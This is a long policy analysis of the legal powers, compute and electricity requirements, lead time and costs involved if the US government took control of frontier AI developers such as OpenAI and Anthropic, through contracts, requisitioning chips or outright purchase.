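The Supreme Court's main ruling on seizures is *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills because the workers were about to strike. The managers stayed and ran the mills for the government. Eight weeks later the Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to seize the mills, and he returned them.

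Judges now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case, which put presidential actions into three categories:

1. If Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
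3. If the action goes against what Congress has said or implied, the president's power is at its lowest. A court will allow the action only if the Constitution gives that power to the president alone.

Suppose a president ordered officials to occupy Microsoft's largest AI data centres and run them for a national project. The government would argue that Congress had authorised this, because the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president allocate "facilities". Microsoft would answer that allocating the use of a building is different from taking possession of it. Congress dealt with possession separately, in Title II of the act, and let that title expire. It has since renewed the act repeatedly without restoring Title II.

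Microsoft probably has the better argument. If a court accepted it, the court would see the seizure as going against Congress's implied wishes, and the president would very likely lose. The justices made a similar inference in 1952, because in 1947 Congress had considered letting the president seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. They ruled against Truman even though American soldiers were fighting in Korea at the time.

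If a court thought Congress had never considered the matter, the seizure would fall into the twilight zone. A president might have a good chance of winning such a case during a real emergency, for example if a foreign government was stealing a model.

One surviving law, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, does authorise seizures. It lets the president order articles or materials that Congress has authorised for the exclusive use of the armed forces. If a company that can produce them refuses, the president can take over its plant, with compensation. The *Youngstown* opinion mentions this law, but Truman hadn't followed its procedure. To use this law on an AI company, the government would have to argue that a trained model is an "article" and a data centre is a plant that produces it. Congress would also have to authorise the purchase first. "Exclusive use" hardly describes a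 model that millions of people pay for, though it could describe one that the military had specially commissioned.

A ruling against the government might also come too late. A district judge ruled against Truman three weeks after the seizure, and the companies got back the same mills they had lost. Three weeks would be plenty of time for officials to copy a model's weights and learn how the developer had trained it. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but they would still know the methods.

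### When the state has to pay

Under eminent domain, the government can take private property for public use if a valid law authorises it. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, usually the market value. This is a separate issue from *Youngstown*, because offering to pay doesn't make a seizure legal if the president has no authority for it. If Congress has authorised the seizure, the owner usually can't stop it and can only sue for compensation.

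Federal agencies use eminent domain mostly for land. An agency with authority to acquire a site can file a declaration in court, deposit its estimate of the value and become the owner immediately, even if the price is still in dispute. The government could use this procedure to get land for a new data centre or a power line to it. But the procedure only covers land and buildings, and most of an AI company's value is in its chips, model weights, methods and staff.

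The Supreme Court has held that the government must also pay for several other kinds of property. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it held that taking a share of farmers' raisins was a taking, just as taking their land would be, so chips would surely count too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), it held that trade secrets can be property, which probably covers unpublished weights and training methods. Employees aren't property, and paying a company's shareholders wouldn't oblige its employees to stay.

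Temporary control can also be expensive. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, leaving the company unable to serve its regular customers. In *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court said the owner was due compensation for the harm to the business as well as rent for the building and machines. A government that took over OpenAI for two years could face a similar claim involving many more customers.

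Restrictions are cheaper. In 1942 the War Production Board closed the country's gold mines because it wanted the miners and equipment for other work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that this wasn't a taking, since the government hadn't used the mines itself. By that reasoning, an order to stop training commercial models might cost the government nothing, while an order to hand over the same chips would require payment. (Modern courts do sometimes award compensation for regulation that goes too far, but companies find those cases hard to win.)

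### Keeping research secret

A secret project would also need the power to silence people outside the government. The ordinary classification system, which rests on a presidential order, covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. If an Anthropic researcher discovers a better training method at work, officials can't just classify it under that order. They could give Anthropic a classified contract, which would bind the people working on it, but the company would have to agree.

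Since 1946, the Atomic Energy Act has restricted almost all information about how to design nuclear weapons and produce the material for them. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it's restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. An equivalent law for AI, which only Congress could pass, would let the government stop companies from publishing certain methods and stop their staff from taking those methods to a competitor.

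The closest substitute today is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets officials keep a patent application secret if publication would harm national security. AI companies can avoid it by not applying for patents, and they often prefer to keep their best methods secret anyway.

A born-secret law for AI would face a First Amendment challenge, and there is little precedent. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. But in 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, even though the writer had used public sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the restriction was constitutional.

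AI would be a harder case for the government than the hydrogen bomb, because bomb designs have few uses outside weapons, whereas a method that makes a model better at biology or hacking may also make it better at tutoring. A law that restricted only model weights and a short list of dangerous techniques would have a much better chance in court than one that covered machine learning research in general.

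### What Congress has considered

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) addresses nationalisation more directly than any other bill. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test AI systems for dangers such as loss of human control. The programme would also develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise.

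So the bill asks for options and doesn't authorise anyone to nationalise a company. Its immediate effects would still be considerable:

- It would apply to anyone developing a system with more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. By Epoch AI's figures, that excludes GPT-4 but includes Grok 3.
- Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model weights if the energy secretary asked for them.
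- A developer that refused couldn't release its system, and would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day.
- The secretary would send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The minimum fine would total $365 million a year, less than 1% of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute for 2026, so the ban on release would matter more to a large developer than the fine. The power to demand weights may be the most important part, because a later takeover would be much easier for a government that already had copies of every leading model.

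Senator Sanders's bill would transfer ownership. A court would require compensation if it considered the transfer a taking rather than a tax. Other proposals would restrain the executive. A Senate defence bill would limit the Pentagon's direct investments in companies and create a board to oversee those investments (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

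### What a president could do without Congress

The table shows how far a president could probably go towards each form of control under existing law. The entries that depend on the DPA hold only if Congress keeps renewing it.

| Form of control | What the president could do alone | What would need Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing | Demand information under the DPA, or make testing a condition of federal contracts | A lasting duty to submit models, with its own penalties |
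| A say over release | Block foreign access through export controls | A licence for release within the US |
| Priority contracts | Put government orders first | The money to pay for them |
| Part ownership | Negotiate a stake, if an existing law provides the funds | Taking shares from an unwilling company |
| A single project | Approve a voluntary agreement, or try an allocation order | Clear power to pool chips and research by force |
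| Secrecy | Classify work done for the government | Restrictions on private research |
| Outright nationalisation | Almost nothing in peacetime | A law authorising it, and money for compensation |

The president's position is much stronger with willing companies. A voluntary agreement, some large cloud contracts and a set of priority orders could bring several developers into one project within months, using money Congress had already approved. Threats could bring in some of the unwilling companies. Baker observes that a government can sometimes get results by having a power, without using it. Before Hegseth's deadline, most leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

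A company that still refused could probably keep its weights and researchers out of the project until Congress passed a new law. In the meantime, it might lose federal contracts, foreign customers, and access to chips it rented from a cloud company that cooperated.

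## Gathering the chips and the electricity

If the cloud companies cooperated, a national project would have most of the country's AI chips. In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that this would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 500 times as much computing as Grok 3 took and 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Their notes give enough detail to check the calculations. Those for chips are mostly right, but the electricity figure looks much too low, and the companies have since bought chips faster than the estimate assumed.

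### The estimate, step by step

Berg and Ho work out the size of the run in two ways. In one, the government spends $244 billion a year for three years:

1. About 80% of the money buys hardware.
2. In 2025 a dollar of hardware bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, which implies about $45,000 for an H100. Chips become 30% better value each year, so the three budgets together buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times as much as the first one.
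3. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
4. The chips reach 40% of their maximum speed, because they spend a lot of time waiting for data. Engineers call this percentage utilisation.
5. The run uses 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles the speed.

Multiplying all this together gives

0.8 × 3.99 × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP,

as Berg and Ho say.

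In the other version, the government consolidates chips that American companies would have bought anyway. Extending the trend in Nvidia's sales gives about 27 million H100 equivalents. Berg and Ho say these could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, but with the same utilisation and number format the answer is

27 million × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP,

where 9.9 × 10¹⁴ is an H100's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers, in FLOP per second. To get to 3 × 10²⁹, the chips would have to average 65% of their maximum speed for more than three months, which would be remarkable. The mistake (if it is one) doesn't matter much, because the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is close to the lower answer.

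### Why 7.4 gigawatts is too low

Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of electricity, compared with New York City's average of 5.7 GW. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts. Berg and Ho add 10% for cooling and other overheads, so each H100 needs about 1,400 watts and 27 million would need 38 GW. Newer chips do more work per watt, which lowers the total to about 18.5 GW. Multiplying by the 40% utilisation gives 7.4 GW.

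The last step is hard to justify. At 40% utilisation a chip's arithmetic units are idle for much of the time, and they use less power when idle. But the memory and network links are still fetching data for them, and the cooling pumps keep running. Epoch AI finds that data centres' average draw is typically 60–80% of their capacity, after allowing for idle time and maintenance. On that basis the chips would draw 11–15 GW on average. The supply also has to meet peak demand, so 18.5 GW is the better figure for planning a power station.

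Even 18.5 GW looks optimistic compared with real data centres. The table shows four of the largest, using figures from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) and its related research. IT power is the maximum power the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling.

| Site | Owner | Main users | Millions of H100 equivalents | IT power (megawatts) | Watts per H100 equivalent |
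|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1.11 | 946 | 851 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1.02 | 824 | 809 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 0.82 | 1,037 | 1,268 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 0.77 | 636 | 827 |

New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips. The other three sites average about 830 watts per H100 equivalent. Cooling and other overheads add about 30% across the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks, which would bring the total to nearly 1,100 watts. At that rate, 27 million H100 equivalents would need about 29 GW of capacity. Chips installed in 2027 should be more efficient, but they would have to be about four times as efficient to reduce the requirement to 7.4 GW.

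This matters because Berg and Ho conclude that power wouldn't hold a project back. Companies were already planning 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. Berg and Ho also suggest expanding a site such as Abilene, where developers had already planned 3.4 GW, by taking electricity from nearby power stations. Reaching 7.4 GW that way would take 2–3% of the generating capacity in Texas, and reaching 18.5 GW would take nearly 10%. At Homer City in Pennsylvania, their other example, reaching 18.5 GW would take 29% of the state's capacity. They assume that the government could requisition this power under the Defense Production Act, but the part of the act that allowed this has lapsed.

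However, all these figures are for a single enormous site, which Berg and Ho chose as the hardest case. Chips that are already running have electricity where they are, so a project that left them in place would need extra power only for new chips.

### What the companies have bought since

The US may already have the 27 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put total worldwide sales at about 20 million by the end of 2025. Capacity has since grown at a rate of about 2.6 times a year, and 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the US, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If both figures hold through 2026, total sales will reach about 52 million by the end of December, including 37 million for use in the US. If chips take three to six months to install after they are sold, 23–30 million of those 37 million will be working by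 then.

This is a projection, and it includes Google's own chips, which Berg and Ho left out. Even so, the country seems to have reached their total about a year early and without a national project. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, projected 100 million H100 equivalents worldwide by December 2027. At the current rate, buyers would pass that number in about September. The American share would be around 72 million, enough for a 100-day run of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

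Private spending has also caught up with the hypothetical state budget. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI-related investment in the US was about 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, the same share as Berg and Ho's Apollo budget. The estimate is approximate because it counts all spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend as AI spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle have told investors to expect about $755 billion of capital spending in 2026, compared with $226 billion in 2024. The 2026 total includes some spending on warehouses and foreign sites, but it is about three times the $244 billion Apollo budget.

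A government that added $244 billion a year would therefore bid against these companies for the same chips and push up the price. AI capital spending is close to $1 trillion a year worldwide, so the extra money would increase the total by about a quarter at most. Almost all the gain from a national project now has to come from consolidation.

State money would matter more if private money ran short. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the same five companies' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they increasingly depend on lenders and investors. But Epoch's case study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

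Those five companies also own most of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI calculates that their share grew by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. A government would need agreement from only a few large owners to get most of the chips. Ownership can be complicated, though, because data centre developers or outside investors part-own some sites, and some chips are collateral for loans (Epoch AI credits such chips to the technology company involved).

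### Moving chips and reassigning their hours

A government could consolidate chips by moving them to one place, or by leaving them where they are and deciding whose work they do. Moving them makes little sense. Colossus 2, the largest site by computing capacity, has about 4% of the 27 million. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the biggest sites planned for around the end of 2027 should hold 3.5–3.7 million each, or about one in seven of the 27 million. Workers would also have to disconnect the chips, transport them and install them somewhere with enough power and cooling, and the chips would do no computing in the meantime. In early 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to bring even newly delivered hardware into use, though it later cut this to weeks.

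Reassigning computing hours is much quicker, and companies already do it. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built to train its own models, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone gave Anthropic about 300,000 H100 equivalents without moving any chips. A national project could do the same on a larger scale through contracts or allocation orders.

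Officials would first have to find the chips. The 86 sites that Epoch AI had mapped by September 2026 held only about 44% of the world's AI compute. The known American sites are spread across many states, with 14 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia.

Getting reassigned chips to work on the same model is harder. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that about three quarters of Google's compute comes from its own TPU chips. The other big owners rely mostly on Nvidia, though Amazon also has large numbers of its own Trainium chips. Engineers write much of their training software for one type of chip and would have to adapt it for the others. The unit "H100 equivalent" doesn't reflect this difficulty because it compares chips only by their maximum speed, and Epoch AI warns that they have different strengths and weaknesses. The easiest solution would probably be to use Nvidia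 chips for the main training run and the others for separate work, such as experiments or serving customers.

The sites also have to exchange an enormous amount of data. In the usual method, each site works on a different batch of text and calculates how it would adjust every weight in the model. The sites then average their adjustments before taking the next step. Suppose the model has 10 trillion weights and each adjustment takes up one byte. Each site has to send about 10 terabytes at every step, which takes 8 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits a second, but 80 seconds over a 1-terabit link. If the calculation takes 30 seconds, the slower link leaves the chips idle nearly three quarters of the time. (These are invented but fairly realistic numbers.)

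Engineers can reduce the waiting by sending data while the chips calculate, or by letting each site take many steps before averaging with the others, though the second method may make the model a little worse. The large cloud companies have an advantage because they can put new data centres near their old ones and lay fast links between them. They have had much less reason to link their sites to a competitor's. A project that wanted Microsoft's chips in Georgia to train a model together with Oracle's in Texas might need new connections, which would be difficult to arrange at short notice.

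Even with all the chips connected, developers would train smaller models before starting a run 500 times larger than Grok 3's, to check that their method still works as they scale it up and to find faults early. Berg and Ho think such tests are partly why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected. If a project increased the scale tenfold at a time, it would need three steps to reach 500 times. At 100 days each, the steps would take most of a year, and extra chips would do little to shorten that.

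Most of the chips are already in use for other work. The figure of 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP assumes that all of that work stops for 100 days. If the project left half the chips for existing customers, the run would be half the size. The owners would also want compensation for the revenue they lost on any chips they gave up.

### Getting more chips and more power

To grow faster than the companies were already growing, a project would need new chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that almost all of them come from a single company in Taiwan, TSMC. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data, and advanced packaging, the process that joins the two. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes this memory as an increasingly binding constraint and notes that its main producers are two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch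 AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) also describes growing strain on the supply chain.

A priority order couldn't make factories in Taiwan and South Korea produce more chips. It would only give the project chips that other American companies would have bought, which is another way of consolidating the supply.

War over Taiwan would change this calculation. Berg and Ho point out that Nvidia might be unable to supply the chips, although a war would also give the government more reason to push ahead. If Taiwan's chip factories stopped, American compute would hardly grow. Pooling existing compute would be almost the only way to train a much larger model, and the government wouldn't give up much growth by disrupting the industry. The government would face a harder choice if it began a project in peacetime because of the danger to Taiwan, since companies would still be more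 than doubling their compute every year.

Electricity is the other limit on growth. Developers have built some of the largest data centres in under two years, and the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Power stations take longer to build: in 2024 Epoch AI thought developers would have to plan new ones three to five years ahead, and Berg and Ho cite about five years for a plant of more than 3 GW. Large sites also need new transmission lines and substations before they can draw power from the grid.

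Berg and Ho expect government backing to speed things up, and they calculate that 7.4 GW of gas plant would cost only about $8 billion. At the same price, 18.5 GW would cost $20 billion, much less than the chips would cost. But funding wouldn't make the turbines available immediately. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and only GE Vernova is American. As with chips, a priority order would mostly take equipment away from other American buyers.

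Companies are already planning on this scale. OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so one company is planning for more power than Berg and Ho thought the entire project would need. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that a partnership between the chip designer Broadcom and two investment firms aims to provide more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. Such plans often slip. If these succeed, the government won't need to build a separate power supply for the project. If they fail for lack of turbines or grid connections, the government would probably face the same shortages.

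### How far ahead pooling would put the project

Berg and Ho estimate that pooling would give the project four to five times the compute of the largest single developer. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing by about that factor each year, so the project would be roughly a year ahead. The table repeats this calculation with Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, assuming fourfold annual growth.

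| What the government pools | Compared with | Multiple | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used by the five leading developers | OpenAI's chips | 3.5 | 11 months |
| All AI chips running in the US | OpenAI's chips | 5.0–6.6 | 14–16 months |
| All AI chips running in the US | All of Google's chips, including those it rents out | 2.9 | 9 months |

So a head start of about a year over OpenAI still looks right, but the head start over Google is smaller because Google could in principle take chips back from its cloud customers.

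Pooling chips explains only part of the claimed two-year lead. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training run would have become 32 times bigger between July 2025 and the end of 2027 without any project. The project's run, at 500 times bigger, would be about 16 times larger than that, equal to two more years of growth. Pooling accounts for a factor of four or five of that 16. The rest must come from putting nearly all the chips into a single run, whereas a company divides its chips between experiments, training and customers. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected the largest run two years later to use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents. Berg and Ho's 27 million is 11 times that, which would put the project about 21 months ahead.

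Growth at the leading companies will probably reduce the gain from pooling. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years. Each time the largest developer's share doubles, the multiple from pooling halves, which shortens the project's head start by six months. If one company already used nearly all the chips, pooling would add almost nothing.

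The practical difficulties would also shorten Berg and Ho's two-year head start. Leaving half the chips for existing customers halves the size of the run, which shortens the head start by six months. If chips that aren't Nvidia's make up 30% of the remainder and the engineers can't use them in the same run, it shrinks by another three. If the merger also interrupts the developers' test runs for six months while teams move, agree on a method and rewrite software, only nine months remain. The last two assumptions are guesses, and a well-run project might do better. But if they are right, the government would have taken over the country's AI industry for a fairly short lead.

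## Working out the cost

Even a nine-month lead might be worth having if it were cheap. The cost of a national project depends mainly on whether the government hires the AI companies, takes over the use of some of the country's chips, or buys the leading developers. Hiring the companies could cost less than a tenth of the defence budget. Buying just OpenAI and Anthropic would cost more than a third of what the federal government spends in a year.

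### What OpenAI and Anthropic are worth

OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so the best guide to its value is the valuation investors agreed to in its latest funding round. That was about $850 billion in June 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). By early November it had risen to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI had first sought $1.4 trillion.

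Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November, at $83 each. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) uses a "fully diluted" count, which includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. That valuation implies about 18 billion shares. The price fell to $73.85 the following week, after a wider pullback in technology stocks, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December it passed $122, and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the company's value at nearly $2.2 trillion.

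Both companies' revenues are much smaller than these valuations. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter and spent $17.5 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). By the end of October its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, though this is the company's own unaudited figure (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025 (capefearadvisors, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). That revenue figure is far out of date, so the calculations here assume OpenAI takes in $50 billion a year.

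### Three budgets

The estimate starts with the price of using one H100 equivalent for a year, which is roughly $10,000. On Berg and Ho's figures, hardware with that much computing speed cost about $35,000 in 2026, or $43,000 with buildings and other costs. The yearly price spreads that $43,000 over five years and adds about $700 a year for electricity and a small profit.

Actual rents can be higher. Anthropic's deal for the Colossus sites, which InterCapital lists at up to $45 billion through May 2029, works out at about $17,500 a year per H100 equivalent if we guess that Anthropic gets half of Colossus 2. Short-term compute costs more still. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on it in the third quarter, at a cost "significantly more" than that of its long contracts, according to its share prospectus, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.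 A range of $10,000 to $20,000 a year per H100 equivalent seems reasonable.

**Contracts.** The government could pay developers to train models for it. If they used 2.5 million H100 equivalents, about what Epoch AI expected the largest private run to use in late 2027, the compute would cost $25–50 billion a year. Staff and profit would add 20–50%, for a total of $30–75 billion a year. The government would owe no compensation, and customers would lose nothing if the companies could find the extra chips.

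**Half the chips.** If the project instead takes half of the country's roughly 27 million H100 equivalents for a year, the rent is $135–270 billion, plus perhaps $10 billion for staff and software. An order this large would push annual rents well above $20,000 per H100 equivalent if the owners could bargain freely. Requisitioning the chips at the earlier market rent would avoid this increase, which is probably the best financial argument for compulsion.

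A developer that divides its compute about evenly between research and serving customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, could lose half its chips and still serve all its customers by stopping its research. If it carried on with research, it might lose up to half its revenue, which for OpenAI and Anthropic together would be about $65 billion a year. Their profits would fall by less because they'd no longer pay rent on the missing chips, although some of Anthropic's contracts oblige it to pay for capacity it doesn't use. The government might have to make up the loss, as it did for the Omaha laundry, or might owe nothing, as with the gold mines.

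**Full purchase.** At the late-November low, when Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, buying both Anthropic and OpenAI would have cost $2.6 trillion. At the price on 3 December, buying both would have cost about $3.5 trillion. Anthropic costs $60–80 billion a year to run, and OpenAI probably costs $70–100 billion if compute makes up half or more of its spending. The companies' income would cover most or all of these running costs for as long as the government kept serving their customers, but none of them if the project used every chip.

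| Billions of dollars, first year | Contracts | Half the chips | Buying OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New equipment and buildings | 3–10 | 10–40 | 0–10 |
| Running cost, after income from customers | 30–75 | 145–280 | 0–50 |
| Compensation | 0 | Included in rent | 2,600–3,500 |
| Revenue lost | 0 | 0–65 | 0–130 |
| **Total** | **33–85** | **155–385** | **2,600–3,700** |
| Share of GDP | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.2% | 8–12% |
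| Share of federal spending | 0.5–1.2% | 2.2–5.5% | 37–53% |

The equipment figures are guesses at the cost of power, fast links and secure buildings. The shares are based on an assumed GDP of about $31 trillion and assumed federal spending of about $7 trillion.

As a share of GDP, taking half the chips would cost somewhat more than the Manhattan Project or Apollo did in its peak year. The purchase would cost at least twenty times as much as either did by that measure, or about three years of defence spending at roughly $1 trillion a year. It would give the project only the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic already rent, so a government that also wanted half the country's chips would have to pay most of the cost in the middle column too.

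The comparison with Apollo somewhat overstates the cost of the purchase, though, because the government would own two companies that it could sell again. Anthropic alone had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It then raised about $90 billion more by selling most of the 1.127 billion shares in its public offering, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November had closed. The government would also borrow the money. At 4.5% interest, $3 trillion of new debt would cost $135 billion a year, or about 0.4% of GDP, which is close to the Manhattan Project's peak. The borrowing would, however, add roughly a tenth to the federal debt that investors hold.

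The new owner would also take on the companies' bills. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, with $70.7 billion due in the year from October 2026 and an average of about $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. The share price already reflects these commitments, so they shouldn't be added to the purchase price. But a government that shut down the commercial business would still owe the money, without $81 billion a year from customers to help pay it. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the customers can leave at any time, so they might not come back after a temporary takeover.

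### Why the largest companies are harder to buy

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have no separate shares for their AI work. To acquire Google DeepMind by buying shares, the government would have to buy Google's parent, Alphabet, including the search engine and YouTube. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon were together worth roughly $10 trillion at the end of 2025, about a third of GDP. Meta would add more than $1.5 trillion.

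The government could try to take only the AI divisions, as the Sanders bill would. But they have no market price, and it would be hard to decide what belongs to them. The same Google chips can train a model, choose advertisements and serve cloud customers. Alphabet could also argue that its search business would lose much of its value without its own AI, and seek compensation for that loss.

Buying only the independent developers would send a lot of public money to these same giants. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, lists Google, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the main investors in the offering. Google would be paid for its Anthropic shares and would then collect on Anthropic's $121.3 billion commitment to Google's cloud. At OpenAI, 26% of the compensation would go to the non-profit foundation, about $325 billion at the November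 valuation. (The foundation's holdings, including some rights to further shares, were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).)

### Paying only for control

A government that mainly wanted to direct the research might not need to buy all the shares. Porcaro (2026) examines some cheaper options in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* In an ordinary company, the government could take 51% of the shares and replace the board.

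The government could buy every ordinary share in Anthropic, for more than $2 trillion, and still have a minority of the votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special kinds of share. Class T shares let a trust choose most of the directors, and a single Class F share gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on other matters. The government could instead seize only these special shares, which carry control of the company but no right to its profits.

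Porcaro thinks a court would put their value above zero but perhaps far below $1.4 trillion, Anthropic's target valuation at the time. Ordinary shareholders might have a weak case, because Anthropic warned them that the trust could act against their financial interests. Mark Zuckerberg has 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the stock. His stock would be worth around $200 billion if the company were worth $1.5 trillion.

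Porcaro presents this as a hypothesis and expects courts to be sceptical. The savings also depend on the government leaving the business fairly intact. If it diverted Anthropic's chips from customers to a national project, the other shareholders could argue that it had effectively taken their property too, and the cost might rise back towards the full price.

### Which day's price

Compensation normally depends on market value on the day of the taking, and for Anthropic the choice of day makes an enormous difference.

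| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's value |
|---|---|
| February, during the Pentagon's ultimatum | $380 billion |
| May, funding round | $965 billion |
| 18 November, public offering | $1.5 trillion |
| Late November, lowest price | $1.3 trillion |
| 3 December | $2.2 trillion |

The February figure comes from Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). Buying the company then would have cost about a sixth of the December price. Between the late-November low and 3 December alone, the price rose by about $870 billion, not much less than a year's defence spending.

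A threat of seizure would push a company's share price down, but it might not reduce what the government has to pay. When American courts value land, they generally ignore changes in value caused by the planned taking itself. Suppose Anthropic is worth $2.2 trillion, and its shares fall by 30% when officials say they are considering a takeover. If a court applied the same rule to shares, the government would owe the original $2.2 trillion rather than the new market value of $1.54 trillion.

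It would be very hard to work out how much of a fall in the share price the threat of a takeover had caused. On 4 December Anthropic's shares reached a record $124.17 and had dropped to $114.44 by 9.47 a.m., 17 minutes after the market opened, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. That drop cut the company's value by about $175 billion, with no takeover in prospect. Ordinary regulation could also lower the price, and owners usually have to bear that loss. So a government that restricted a company's releases for a year and then bought it might pay much less, unless a court decided that the restrictions had been part of the takeover plan. Shareholders would argue that they had, and would probably ask for a takeover premium too. A premium of 25% would add $650–875 billion to the cost of buying both developers.

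### Costs outside the budget

A project could cost investors a lot of money that would never appear in the federal accounts. If fear of seizure cut 10% from the value of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, their shareholders would lose about $1 trillion. Many of those shareholders are ordinary savers. Anthropic is due to join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, and funds that track the index will then have to buy its shares.

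Companies that build data centres often rely on long leases, such as Anthropic's, to get loans. If the government cancelled those leases, the builders might be unable to repay, and a lender with a claim on the chips couldn't sell them while the project was using them.

The largest indirect cost might be the investment deterred by the threat of seizure. If an investor wants a return of 12% a year from a data centre and sees a 10% chance each year that the government will seize it for half its value, the expected loss is 5% a year. The investor now needs a return of about 17%, and many projects won't return that much. If the five largest owners of chips cut their planned capital spending by a third, the government would have to spend about $250 billion a year just to keep chips and power growing as before.

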